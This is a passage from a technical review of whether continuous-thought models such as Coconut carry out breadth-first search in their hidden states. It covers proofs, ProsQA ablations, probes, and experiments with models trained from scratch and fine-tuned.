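The O(n²) figure is an upper bound, which weakens the comparison. Some written chain of that length succeeds, but a much shorter one might too. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes a search that can produce such a long chain. After choosing a node to expand, the model writes a token for every node in the graph, recording whether an edge leads there, so expanding up to n nodes takes up to about n² tokens. Most of those tokens record that there is no edge, and the frontier written out earlier for the example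 graph needed only seven node names. Proving that continuous thoughts need fewer steps would require showing that no short written chain can succeed, which Zhu and colleagues list as future work.

Lower bounds for written chains now exist, but none gives the full gap. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reachability requires a chain at least proportional to |E| log |V| in the worst case, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes. The prompts write each node as a binary number, so this is roughly the length of the prompt. A written breadth-first search with a queue achieves this bound. For a graph of 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, the bound is about 20,000 steps, ignoring constants, compared with a million for n².

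The graphs in the proof are shaped like ladders, with a pair of nodes for each bit in a string. One node represents an even number of 1s so far and the other an odd number. The edges to the next pair run straight ahead if the bit is 0 and cross over if it is 1. The even node at the start reaches the even node at the end only if the string contains an even number of 1s, which a model cannot determine without using every bit. The path has about half as many hops as the graph has nodes, so a continuous chain would need about n/2 steps, compared with roughly n log n for a written one. The proof therefore gives a modest gap on these graphs, but no general gap between D and n².

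The lower bound also applies to a weaker kind of transformer, in which each head attends to exactly one position, whereas the continuous construction depends on a head that spreads its attention over many edges at once. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether models with ordinary attention could use much shorter written chains. On a graph of small diameter, such models might not need a chain, because extra layers can do the hops before the model writes anything. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a depth that grows with log n is enough for any graph.

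Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, come closer to a separation by looking at computation in general. They represent a calculation as a graph of operations, each of which needs the results of earlier ones. A written chain can do one operation at a time, in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size. A latent model, of either the Coconut or the looped type, can do all the operations at one level together, so the number of steps is proportional to the graph's depth. The latent model again needs more width, since the bound on its parameters grows with the number of operations while the bound for the written model does not. Xu and Sato compare this width to the number of processors in a parallel computer.

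Their separation concerns chains much shorter than the input, whose length is n. With log n steps, a sufficiently wide latent model can solve every problem in TC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth whose gates test whether enough of their inputs are on. Written chains of log n tokens stay within TC⁰, the corresponding class for constant depth, because there are only polynomially many possible chains of that length and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. For each higher power of log n, both classes move up one level. If the classes differ, as most theorists expect but nobody has proved, latent reasoning is strictly stronger for the same number of steps. Reachability is in TC¹ and probably not in TC⁰, so log n written tokens are probably too few to solve it. The result does not rule out solving it with a written chain of n tokens.

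Xu and Sato also trained models to decide whether one node was reachable from another in graphs of 32 nodes. A looped model was right 95.8 per cent of the time with four passes and 99.0 per cent with six. A model using written chains of thought was right 88.2 per cent of the time with 32 steps and 100 per cent with 64. Fewer passes don't necessarily mean less computation, because each pass processes the whole sequence again, while a written token adds only one position. Xu and Sato argue that the time taken is comparable, since modern hardware runs the parallel work in each pass efficiently. They used looped models because Coconut was harder to train, so the experiment supports the claim about parallel steps but doesn't test continuous thoughts.

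### What sampling adds

Sampling tokens gives a written chain the random draws it needs to run randomised algorithms. A latent model with deterministic steps computes the same states every time, so it can run only deterministic algorithms. This difference matters for problems such as counting how many ways of setting some true-or-false variables satisfy a formula made of alternatives, such as "x and y, or z and not x". An exact count can be infeasible for long formulas, but a program that draws random cases can quickly estimate it to any desired accuracy with high probability. No known deterministic method is equally good for all such formulas.

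Xu and Sato prove a conditional version of this. If some suitable counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones, then written chains can approximate counts that latent chains of any polynomial length cannot. The same holds for sampling evenly from all valid solutions. In their graph-colouring experiment, the written model sampled the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped model's samples were concentrated on a smaller group.

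The theorem assumes that a latent model samples only when it writes an output token. The advantage therefore comes from randomness rather than from text itself, and latent methods can add randomness between hidden steps. The version of CoT2 that draws K tokens does this, and *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) proposes the same kind of step, partly because deterministic thoughts make repeated runs identical and leave reinforcement learning with nothing to explore. But a mixture of sampled tokens can miss a branch, just as a written chain can. If the model draws two tokens at the first hop of the example, there is about a 30 per cent chance that both are a, which leaves b out of the thought.

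## What the Coconut experiments showed, and what breadth-first search requires

In December 2024, five months before the two-layer proof, Hao and colleagues claimed that Coconut searches breadth-first. They never trained Coconut to keep a frontier, and every written solution in its training data followed a single path. They inferred the search from what the trained model wrote when they cut its hidden reasoning short.

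### Replacing written steps with thoughts

Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and a set of questions with written solutions. They first trained the model on the full solutions. In each later stage they deleted one more written step from the front and put continuous thoughts in its place. For a three-step ProsQA solution, with one thought per step, the training text changes like this:

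```
Stage 0   question, "Tom is a terpus.", "Every terpus is a brimpus.",
          "Every brimpus is a lempus.", answer
Stage 1   question, thought, "Every terpus is a brimpus.",
          "Every brimpus is a lempus.", answer
Stage 2   question, thought, thought, "Every brimpus is a lempus.", answer
Stage 3   question, thought, thought, thought, answer
```

The longest ProsQA solutions have six steps, so training continues to stage 6. The finished model always uses six thoughts, even when the solution has fewer steps.

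Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. Hao and colleagues left the question and the thoughts out of the loss and counted only the remaining text. Training still shapes the thoughts, because it traces prediction errors in that text back through them and adjusts the weights that produced them. A thought therefore only has to help the model predict what follows, even if it doesn't resemble the step it replaced. It could store a frontier, but it could equally store the answer or nothing useful.

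### A test designed to require search

Hao and colleagues created ProsQA because an existing test, ProntoQA, had only small distracting branches. A ProsQA question lists "is a" statements about invented categories and ends with a choice such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The statements form a graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 edges, and the shortest route to the answer averages 3.8 hops. By the rough estimate in the previous section, one of GPT-2's 768-number vectors could hold all the nodes in a graph of average size.

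A program builds each graph from two unconnected nodes, one of which becomes the person in the question. It adds the other nodes one at a time, attaching them more often to deep nodes, which makes the routes longer. It also prevents about 70 per cent of the new nodes from descending from one of the two starting nodes, which keeps two separate families of similar size. The right answer is a leaf (a node with no outgoing edges) that descends from the person's node, and the wrong answer is a decoy leaf from the other family, like h in the example graph.

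However, the design does not require a model to search forward from the person. In the question about Tom, three rounds of forward search reach eight categories. Working backward from "lempus" also takes three hops, but passes through only three other categories on the way to Tom. Working backward from "scrompus" never reaches Tom. A model could answer by searching from the candidates, or from both ends at once. GPT-2's twelve layers might also complete several hops before the model produces its first thought.

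### The evidence for breadth-first search

To study Coconut's latent reasoning, Hao and colleagues trained a variant in which each example had a 0.3 probability of coming from another training stage, which kept the model from forgetting how to write out its steps. They could then end the latent mode after zero to six thoughts and have the model write the rest of the solution. With more thoughts, the model chose the right answer more often and was less likely to invent an edge or follow real edges to the wrong category.

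One question was about a person named Alex, and the correct answer was "bompus". A model trained on written reasoning reached a dead end and then made up an edge that was not in the graph. Coconut wrote a path to an irrelevant node after one latent thought, but found a correct path after two.

The same interruption lets an experimenter score the nodes of the search. After one thought, the model's next sentence has the form "Every X is a Y", where X is the node that the hidden step should have reached. The probability of each possible X is the score for that child of Alex. After two thoughts, the same method scores the grandchildren. Hao and colleagues treat each score as the model's estimate of how likely that node is to lead to the answer.

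After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability at 0.33, followed by "grimpus" at 0.32, "zhorpus" at 0.16 and "sterpus" at 0.01. After two thoughts, "rorpus" led with 0.87. "Rorpus" is a child of one of the other candidates, so a greedy search that had committed to "lempus" could not have reached it.

For each question in the whole test set, Hao and colleagues also added up the scores of the best candidate, the best two and the best three. The gaps between these totals were wide after the first thought, which means that the second and third candidates had substantial scores of their own, and narrower after the second. They interpret this pattern as parallel exploration that becomes more focused as the search goes on.

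Their last piece of evidence concerns a node's height, or its distance from a leaf. "Sterpus" is a leaf, so its edges are enough to reject it, whereas "lempus" and "grimpus" both have a height of two. Across the test set, the scores separated right nodes from wrong ones well at low heights and less well at greater ones. Hao and colleagues argue that latent reasoning helps because it postpones the choice until the search is close to the leaves, where wrong options are easier to recognise.

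Their paper defines height inconsistently, once as the longest distance to a leaf and once as the shortest. In the example graph from the first section, b has a height of one by the shortest route (through e) and two by the longest (through d and g). The difference matters because ruling out a wrong node means checking every route below it, and the shortest distance reflects only one.

### Four conditions and some look-alikes

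A latent model searches breadth-first only if it meets four conditions: coexistence, expansion, use and retention.

Coexistence means that a single state contains at least two frontier nodes for the same question. An average over many questions can't establish this, since it would show both a and b even if the model held only one of them for each question. Expansion means that the next state contains the successors of all those nodes, and that the model found them by following edges from the previous state. If one state contains a and b, the next should contain c, d and e.

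Use means that the answer depends on the nodes in the state, which the test of deleting a or b checks. Retention means that a node stays in the state until the search finds the target or shows that the node is a dead end. The model may drop c, which is a dead end, but not b just because a looks better.

The two-layer construction meets all four conditions. Several other processes can look the same from outside, at least to someone who sees only a list of candidates with probabilities. Suppose that in each case a looks slightly better than b at the start:

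| Process | Contents after one step | Contents after two steps | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | a, b | c, d, e | none |
| Unsure forecaster | odds on a and b | a new guess, probably d | expansion, use |
| Beam search, two places | a, b | two of c, d and e | retention |
| Best-first search | a, b | b, c | expansion |
| Copying a known answer | g | g | coexistence, expansion |

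The forecaster is the model from the first section that is merely undecided about its next word. At the next step it makes a new prediction from the question and doesn't use the earlier odds. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) defines reasoning in superposition as having a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several possible continuations. The forecaster meets this definition, which covers coexistence but none of the other conditions.

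Beam search, the version described earlier, is the closest relative of breadth-first search. It keeps a fixed number of nodes at each depth, so it can lose the right branch. Best-first search would go from a to c in the example while b waited. Both methods consider alternatives and could explain why a model recovers from a bad first choice, but only beam search would support the idea that one hidden step replaces many written ones.

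A model that has already found the answer is the hardest case to detect. Suppose it finds g while processing the question and copies g from one thought to the next. If an experimenter interrupts it and makes it write "Every X is a Y", it has to name a node on the route to g, which it can do by working backward from g. After two steps the right node is d, which is one hop from g and easy to identify. After one step it is b, which is two hops away and harder. The model's probabilities would therefore be more spread out after one step than after two, which would look like a search narrowing its options. It would also score nodes near the leaves more accurately, as Coconut does. This may occur in practice. In GPT-2 models fine-tuned with Coconut's method, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the final answer was the leading candidate from the first step, and that accuracy was 99.0 per cent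 with or without the thoughts.

### How the evidence fares

The scores for Alex's children are weak evidence that the alternatives coexist in the continuous thought. They show that the model had not settled on its next sentence, but they come from that sentence rather than from the thought. The model runs through all its layers again to write the sentence and can attend to the whole question, so the alternatives may appear only at that point.

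*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) supports this doubt with an experiment that repeated the probe over the ProsQA test set and added a control model with pause tokens in place of thoughts. A pause token is a learned placeholder that is the same every time, so it carries nothing forward from the previous step. In Coconut, the nodes that lead to the answer gained probability with each step while uncertainty fell, as Hao and colleagues had reported, but the control model showed the same pattern. In addition, most of the probability was on nodes that lead to the answer, whereas a frontier should contain wrong candidates too.

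Aswal and colleagues also trained a version of Coconut that mixed stages with a probability of 0.3, as Hao and colleagues had for their probe. In GPT-2 this reversed the pattern, with high probabilities for the early nodes and lower ones further from the root. In a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, the probability peaked partway through. Because the pattern appears without continuous thoughts and changes with the mix of training examples, it is poor evidence of a search carried out through those thoughts.

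Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, raise a different objection, that the top candidate in Hao and colleagues' analysis of the whole test set is the model's final answer. This claim doesn't fit the probe as Hao and colleagues describe it, because the probe scores nodes one or two hops from the root and the answer is usually further away. In the question about Alex, the top candidate after one thought was "lempus", but the answer was "bompus". Dilgren and Wiegreffe may still be right that the model settles on its answer early, since a model that copies a known answer could produce these scores.

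The evidence for expansion is that the scores shift from children to grandchildren when the number of thoughts goes from one to two, but the training format would produce this shift even without expansion. During training, the text after one thought always begins with the second written step, and the text after two thoughts begins with the third. The model can therefore infer which step to write from the number of thoughts. It could learn to name a grandchild after two thoughts without storing the children in the first.

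The highest-scoring node changed from "lempus" to "rorpus", a child of "grimpus". This is better evidence because it counts against a search that commits to one node. It also counts against a best-first search that expands one node per thought, which would have expanded "lempus", so "rorpus" would not have appeared. However, "lempus" led "grimpus" by only 0.01, so a slight mismatch between these scores and the model's internal ranking would be enough to reverse their order. A forecaster that made a better guess the second time would also produce this change.

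Hao and colleagues did not directly test whether the model uses its continuous thoughts, because they never changed a thought to see whether the answer changed. Their indirect evidence is that accuracy rises with the number of thoughts. But each additional thought also removes a written step, and so a chance to write an error. The measure of correct reasoning also becomes more lenient, since a partial path counts as correct if any valid beginning could complete it, and an answer with no written path only has to be right. Even with no thoughts, when it had to write out the whole solution, the Coconut model was more accurate than the model trained only on written reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the staged training, which hides the first steps and makes the model look further ahead.

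Hao and colleagues say that the model favours promising nodes and prunes the others, so its retention of nodes differs from that of plain breadth-first search. Dropping "sterpus" is legitimate, because it is a dead end. The narrowing after the second thought is harder to interpret. A shortage of candidates can't explain it, since Aswal and colleagues counted at least two candidate nodes at a depth of two hops in 486 of the 500 test graphs. The model may have correctly rejected the others, or it may have dropped nodes that it had not yet explored. Telling these apart would require checking what lay below each dropped node. The results on height offer some support for retention, because the model neither clearly favours nor rules out nodes that it can't yet evaluate, but a forecaster would behave the same way.

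### Staged training without the thoughts

The strongest evidence against the idea that the thoughts do the search was already in the Coconut paper. Hao and colleagues trained several versions of the model that lacked either the staged training or the thoughts, and tested them on ProsQA and on GSM8k, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems:

| Method | ProsQA, % correct | GSM8k, % correct |
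|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Direct answer, trained without solutions | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Pause tokens, no stages | 75.9 | 16.4 |
| Coconut (stages and continuous thoughts) | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Stages, with pause tokens as thoughts | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Stages, with no thoughts | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Internalised chain of thought | 98.2 | 30.0 |

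Internalised chain of thought, an earlier method by Deng and colleagues, removes the written solution token by token until the model answers directly. Hao and colleagues took its GSM8k score from Deng and colleagues' paper.

On ProsQA, every method that gradually removes the written solution during training scores at least 95.5 per cent, and every other method scores 77.5 per cent or less. This staged training raises accuracy by almost 19 points over direct answering, even when nothing replaces the deleted steps. Adding continuous thoughts gains another 1.5 points, or seven or eight questions out of 500, but gains nothing without the stages. The highest-scoring method has no hidden steps between the question and the answer.

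The result for pause tokens counts especially strongly against the breadth-first account, in which the model completes one round of the search, feeds the result back in, and starts the next round from there. Six thoughts would give GPT-2 six more passes through its twelve layers, each building on the last. Pause tokens add positions that can exchange information through attention, but all the work has to fit within a single pass of twelve layers. If ProsQA required one round of search per thought, replacing the thoughts with pause tokens should have lowered accuracy by far more than 0.4 points.

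Hao and colleagues partly accept this. They conclude that computing capacity may not be what limits models on ProsQA, and they count the versions without thoughts among the methods that show the benefits of reasoning in latent space. That is fair if latent reasoning includes any computation inside the ordinary layers. But it is a different claim from the one about continuous thoughts, and a search inside the ordinary layers would not need to pass a frontier from one thought to the next.

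The full Coconut model might still search through its thoughts even though a model without them does equally well, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. Testing this requires removing the thoughts from a model that has learned to use them. When researchers later did this, fine-tuned models lost almost no accuracy on ProsQA, while small models trained from scratch lost most of theirs.

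The low score for written reasoning is also weak evidence about what written reasoning can do, because Hao and colleagues trained that model on solutions with no dead ends, backtracking or lists of alternatives. It learned to write the greedy path described earlier, and it scored less than a point above the model that answered directly. As in the CoT2 experiments, a model trained to write out whole frontiers would have been a fairer comparison.

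Larger models do much better at written reasoning, even with this training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured accuracy of 74.2 per cent for written reasoning and 98.0 per cent for Coconut with GPT-2, but 95.2 and 97.6 per cent with Llama-3.2-1B. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a similar change with SmolLM2-1.7B, which scored 98.3 per cent with written reasoning and 100 per cent with Coconut. Coconut still made fewer mistakes, but most of the 20-point gap that first suggested an advantage for latent search came from the weakness of a small model.

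### Arithmetic, where the thoughts make a difference

Continuous thoughts do improve accuracy on GSM8k. Coconut scored ten points higher than the version with pause tokens and more than twelve points higher than the one with no thoughts. Its accuracy also rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of thoughts per written step from zero to one to two. Arithmetic problems depend more on long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra passes through the layers help even if the model follows only one line of reasoning.

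Coconut's 34.1 per cent was still well below the 42.9 per cent for written reasoning, but both figures are from tests on GPT-2 in 2024. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports 76.1 per cent for Coconut on a stronger base model, and 89.2 per cent for a newer latent method on the same model.

One GSM8k example gives a small sign of parallel reasoning. For a problem whose answer was 3 × 3 × 60, Hao and colleagues passed the first thought through the output layer and found both "180" and "9" among the most probable tokens. These are the results of two possible first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3, so the thought appears to contain the beginnings of two solutions. Both lead to 540, however, so the model never had to rule either out. The example also seems unusual. When Aswal and colleagues decoded thoughts across the GSM8k test set, they seldom found two different intermediate results in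 the same thought.

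## When training produces a parallel frontier

The original Coconut experiments started from GPT-2, which had already learned to predict ordinary text. Researchers have since produced latent steps by training small networks on graph problems from random initial weights, and by feeding mixtures of token embeddings to pretrained language models without further training. Clear signs of a parallel frontier have appeared mainly in the networks trained from scratch.

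### Two layers trained from scratch

After their proof, Zhu and colleagues tested whether training finds a similar solution. They trained a two-layer transformer with a width of 768 and eight attention heads on ProsQA questions that take three or four hops. Each node had its own token. In stage i of training, the model produced i thoughts and then had to predict only the i-th node on the correct path, whereas Hao and colleagues had trained their model on the whole remaining solution. When the stage number exceeded the length of the path, the model predicted the answer instead.

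The trained two-layer latent model answered almost every question correctly. Two-layer models that reasoned in writing or answered directly each got about 75 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A 12-layer model with written reasoning reached 83 per cent. The latent and written models learned from the same single correct paths, so this comparison is fairer than the one with CoT2, but it still doesn't include a written model trained to list its frontier.

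Inside the network, the first layer copied the source and target of each edge to the edge's marker, as in the construction. For the second layer, Zhu and colleagues added up the attention that each edge received from all eight heads while the model computed each thought, and averaged the totals over the test set:

| Type of edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at an unreached node | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
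| Starts at any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Starts at a frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Lies on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model attends more to edges leaving the frontier than to those leaving older nodes, so it comes closer to a true frontier than the hand-set construction, which weights every reached node equally. But the frontier average includes the edge on the correct path. If one frontier edge in five were on that path, the other four would average about 0.8 at step 2, 0.4 at step 3 and 0.2 at step 4, which is not far above the figure for unreached edges.

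The thoughts narrow in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues took the inner product of each thought with the embedding of each node. In one of three training runs, the average after one step was 5.1 for frontier nodes and 6.4 for the node on the correct path. After four steps, the averages were 2.3 and 9.5. The other two runs gave similar figures. Part of this narrowing is legitimate, because the last node on the path is one of the two candidates in the question. Once the search reaches it, the other branches no longer matter to the answer.

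Zhu and colleagues also trained a variant to predict a random frontier node at each stage instead of the one on the correct path. This variant was also almost always right, and its thoughts resembled those of the first model. Its best possible prediction gives every frontier node the same probability, so training directly rewards a state that holds all of them. The first model was trained to predict only the node on the correct path, yet its thoughts still give weight to the other branches.

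### Why one correct path leaves weight on the others

In *Emergence of Superposition* (September 2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training changes the second layer. They assume that the first layer already copies edges correctly and that all embeddings are at right angles to each other, and they replace softmax attention with linear attention. Because they shuffle the node names during training, the model can't learn that a particular name tends to be right, and the weights that matter reduce to a single number, the index-matching logit μ. It measures how strongly a thought attends to an edge whose source node it contains.

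Suppose the current thought holds K nodes with equal weights. For any node v, let d(v) be the number of edges that lead to v from those K nodes. The model's score for v as the next node is then

score(v) = (1/√K) × (1 if v is already in the thought, otherwise 0, plus μ × d(v))

Training raises the softmax probability of the one node that the written solution names, and it can do so only by changing μ. Zhu and colleagues show that μ changes at a rate proportional to

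d(correct node) − F(μ)

where F(μ) is the average of d(v) over all nodes, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. At first μ is zero, and the model spreads much of its probability over nodes that no reached node points to. F is therefore usually smaller than d for the correct node, and μ rises. But a higher μ raises the score of every node with an edge from the current thought, whether or not that node lies on the correct path. The model has learned a general rule for following edges, so a lesson about one branch also strengthens the others.

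In the example graph, the first thought contains r, a and b, and the correct next node is d. Nodes c, d and e each have one incoming edge from the nodes in the thought, so their scores are equal whatever the value of μ. Training increases μ without limit here because no node has more incoming edges than d.

The result changes if some nodes have more incoming edges than the correct one. Suppose we add an edge from a to e, so that e has two incoming edges and d still has one. F now reaches 1, the value for d, when μ is about 1.4, and training stops there. The model gives e a probability of 22 per cent and d a probability of 10 per cent. If μ had risen to 10, e would have been more than 300 times as likely as d, only because two edges lead to it. Zhu and colleagues regard this limit on μ as the main reason for superposition, since it lets the model follow edges without putting too much probability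 on one branch.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the limit on μ matters less than the shared rule. In the simplified network, the next thought contains every node within one more hop for any positive μ, and e has twice the weight of d however large μ becomes. The limit matters more with ordinary softmax attention, where a large μ could greatly amplify that difference in weight at the next hop. But Zhu and colleagues also trained a real two-layer model with a loss that rewarded putting probability on any frontier nodes. The model's equivalent of μ grew much faster and had not levelled off after 150 epochs (passes through the training data), yet the model reached 99.0 per cent accuracy, against 96.2 per cent for the model trained on single paths.

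The experiments support the predicted course of training on single paths. The gap in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges rose to about 60 and levelled off after roughly 125 epochs. The model then needed far fewer epochs to learn the second step. During that second stage, it also began to favour frontier edges when computing a third and fourth thought, although it had never trained with more than two. This is good evidence that the model learned to expand whatever nodes its current thought contains, rather than just what to predict after one thought and after two.

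The theory's simplified second layer can't work backward from the candidates or plan a complete route, so the only useful thing it can learn is to follow edges from the current thought. The calculation also starts each stage with equally weighted nodes, although the rule it derives produces unequal weights. The theory explains how a frontier can emerge in a small network with few alternatives, but it doesn't predict that one will emerge in a larger network with several ways to solve the problem.

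Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, show that even a network built for the task needs the right training signal. Their network makes one hop per layer in random tree-like graphs. When the loss compares only the last state with the correct set of nodes, the training signal weakens at each layer it passes back through, by a factor of the square root of the average number of branches. With four branches per node, it halves each time. Gu and Fu scored how well the network's final state matched an equally weighted sum of the correct nodes, with 1 being a perfect match. In a three-hop test, the score was 0.37 when they trained only the last state and 0.69 when they trained every state.

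Staged Coconut training may avoid this problem because each new thought comes directly before the scored prediction for one stage. That would fit the original Coconut paper, where continuous thoughts trained without stages did no better than direct answering. However, Coconut's training signal specifies only one correct node, rather than the whole set used in Gu and Fu's better signal.

### What happens without the thoughts

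Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with fine-tuned ones in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three sizes of a newer model, SmolLM2, with Coconut's original method. For the models trained from scratch, they used a version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens and trained each thought to predict the next node, as Zhu and colleagues had. They then removed all the thoughts and measured accuracy on ProsQA:

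| Model | With thoughts, % | Without thoughts, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The fine-tuned models lose at most one percentage point of accuracy when their thoughts are removed. This is strong evidence that they can answer from the question alone, because removing something they needed should have lowered accuracy more. The thoughts could still matter on a few questions. On 17 of 500 test questions, a fine-tuned Coconut model was right with its thoughts and wrong without them, but in those cases its thoughts didn't clearly favour the answer.

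The drop to 13.8 per cent is harder to interpret. Each question has two possible answers, so a model with no useful information, guessing between them, would be right about half the time. If this model was choosing between the two, reversing every choice would make it right 86 per cent of the time, so it still had a good deal of information about the answer.

More likely, the model often named something other than a candidate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe comparing only the two candidate answers for the fine-tuned models. A free choice from the vocabulary would allow other errors. These small models normally answer after several thoughts, so a question with no thoughts is unfamiliar input. The two-layer construction would fail in a similar way. Without thoughts, its answer marker would copy the root instead of the final thought, and the root, the two candidates and a marker would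 tie for the highest score. A random choice among these four would be right 25 per cent of the time.

The intervention shows that the small models depend on having thoughts in the sequence, but the 81-point drop doesn't measure how much search happens in those thoughts, because some of the drop probably comes from disrupting the expected format. Replacing the thoughts with those from a different question would keep the format but remove the relevant information. Deleting single nodes from a thought would test the frontier even more directly.

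The size of the drop also varies between training runs. Over three runs, the two-layer model averaged 96.0 per cent with thoughts and 30.9 per cent without. Four-layer models averaged 96.9 and 33.2 per cent, but one scored 61.8 per cent without thoughts. At eight layers the averages were 83.4 and 67.9 per cent, and at twelve they were 71.7 and 54.4. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say in their main text that extra depth doesn't lead to shortcuts, but these results, from their appendix, suggest that it sometimes does. In their probes of the eight- and twelve-layer models, the final answer appears early, with no sign of the steps leading to it.

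These probes apply the output layer to each thought and group the nodes into the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In the two-layer model, the correct next node has the highest probability during the intermediate steps, but the wrong neighbours still have a substantial share of the probability. In a GPT-2 model trained to write its steps, the correct next node also has the highest probability until the last step, when the answer does. Only in the fine-tuned Coconut model is the answer the most probable from the start, which Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take as a sign that the model copies an answer it already has.

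Pretraining may not be the only reason for the difference. The fine-tuned models had more layers than the two-layer model, learned from whole written solutions, and processed invented names that usually take several tokens each. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues checked one possible cause by training a small model on written solutions and then on continuous thoughts. It still gave weight to the wrong neighbours, although slightly less than before, so learning to write out a path doesn't by itself prevent a parallel state.

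Judged by the four conditions, the two-layer models trained from scratch have the strongest evidence for a parallel frontier of any trained model so far. Their attention patterns support expansion, particularly where the patterns continue for more steps than the training covered. Coexistence is likely but less certain, because the published probes average over many questions. The models' accuracy adds some support, since a model that kept only one branch at each step should often lose the answer, as the written model does. The removal test is evidence that the models use the thoughts as a whole, but it doesn't show that each branch matters. The evidence is weakest for retention, because the other branches lose weight as the search continues and nobody has checked whether this happens only after the model has ruled them out.

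The fine-tuned Coconut models fail the use condition on almost every question. Probes of these models also show no sign of expansion and little sign of coexistence. A frontier could still exist in a form that the output layer doesn't reveal, but the model would hardly need it to answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues add that the ordinary layers may have learned to do the intermediate steps themselves, but they did not test this.

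### Width, depth and training time

A frontier has to fit in one vector, so a wider network should have an advantage over a narrower one, even if the narrower network has more layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this with four models of about 15 million parameters each, which they trained from scratch three times:

| Layers | Width | With thoughts, % | Without thoughts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
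| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The shallow, wide models are more accurate and depend more on their thoughts. The 12-layer model gains only 2.4 points from its thoughts, so it probably never learned to use them to search. In a further test, extra layers also did not make up for a lack of width. No model with 2 to 12 layers and a width of 64 or less exceeded 68.3 per cent.

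Accuracy with two layers was 75.4 per cent at a width of 256, 91.6 per cent at 384 and 96.7 per cent at 768. The graphs have about 28 nodes, and by the rough capacity estimate given earlier, a vector of 256 numbers could store all of them and still allow the two candidates to be distinguished with an error rate below 2 per cent. The space needed to store the nodes therefore can't explain the whole effect. The same vectors must also encode positions and the sources and targets of edges, and the estimate covers only the final comparison, not the hops before it.

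Training conditions also matter. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues found an accuracy of only 62.0 per cent with two layers and a width of 384, almost 30 percentage points below the result of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues at the same depth and width. Doubling or halving the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, lowered the accuracy of their usual model from 98.8 per cent to about 60. When they halved the rate but trained the first stage for longer, accuracy recovered to 97.0 per cent.

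The deepest model, a 12-layer network at the full width of 768, scored 67.4 per cent with the usual settings and 99.6 per cent with the same lower learning rate and longer first stage. Deep models may therefore have done worse in the matched comparison partly because the training schedule suits shallow ones. The evidence that width helps is good, but it doesn't establish that deep networks can't learn a parallel search. The 99.6 per cent score doesn't show that the 12-layer network learned one either, because a deep network could reach that score by a shortcut.

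### Mixing embeddings without training

Soft Thinking (Zhang et al., 2025) feeds back almost the same probability-weighted average of token embeddings as CoT2, but it uses an already trained model without further training. In practice, the average includes only the most probable tokens. When the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model goes back to choosing individual tokens and writes its answer.

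The input therefore contains several candidates by design, but a parallel search would also require the model to follow them. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested this with QwQ-32B on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. For almost a million steps, they compared the model's next prediction after the mixed input with its predictions after the most probable token alone and after the second most probable token alone. The mixed input gave nearly the same prediction as the most probable token, while the second token usually gave a very different one.

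Most of these mixtures were probably already close to a single token. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured mixtures in the same model, the average uncertainty was equivalent to a split of about 95.5 to 4.5 per cent between two tokens. Many of the uncertain cases involved punctuation or prepositions, which have little to do with choosing a line of reasoning. Replacing the mixture with its top token barely changed the hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Because the second token made up so little of the input, this result alone is weak evidence of how the model would treat an even mixture.

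Wu and colleagues also ran a more demanding test. They selected steps at which the two leading tokens would take the text in different directions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens to measure how far the predictions at each layer overlapped with those that each token would produce on its own. The overlap with both grew over the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token's predictions kept rising until it was complete, while the overlap with the second's declined. The model therefore seems to process both options briefly, then drop one before finishing a single step.

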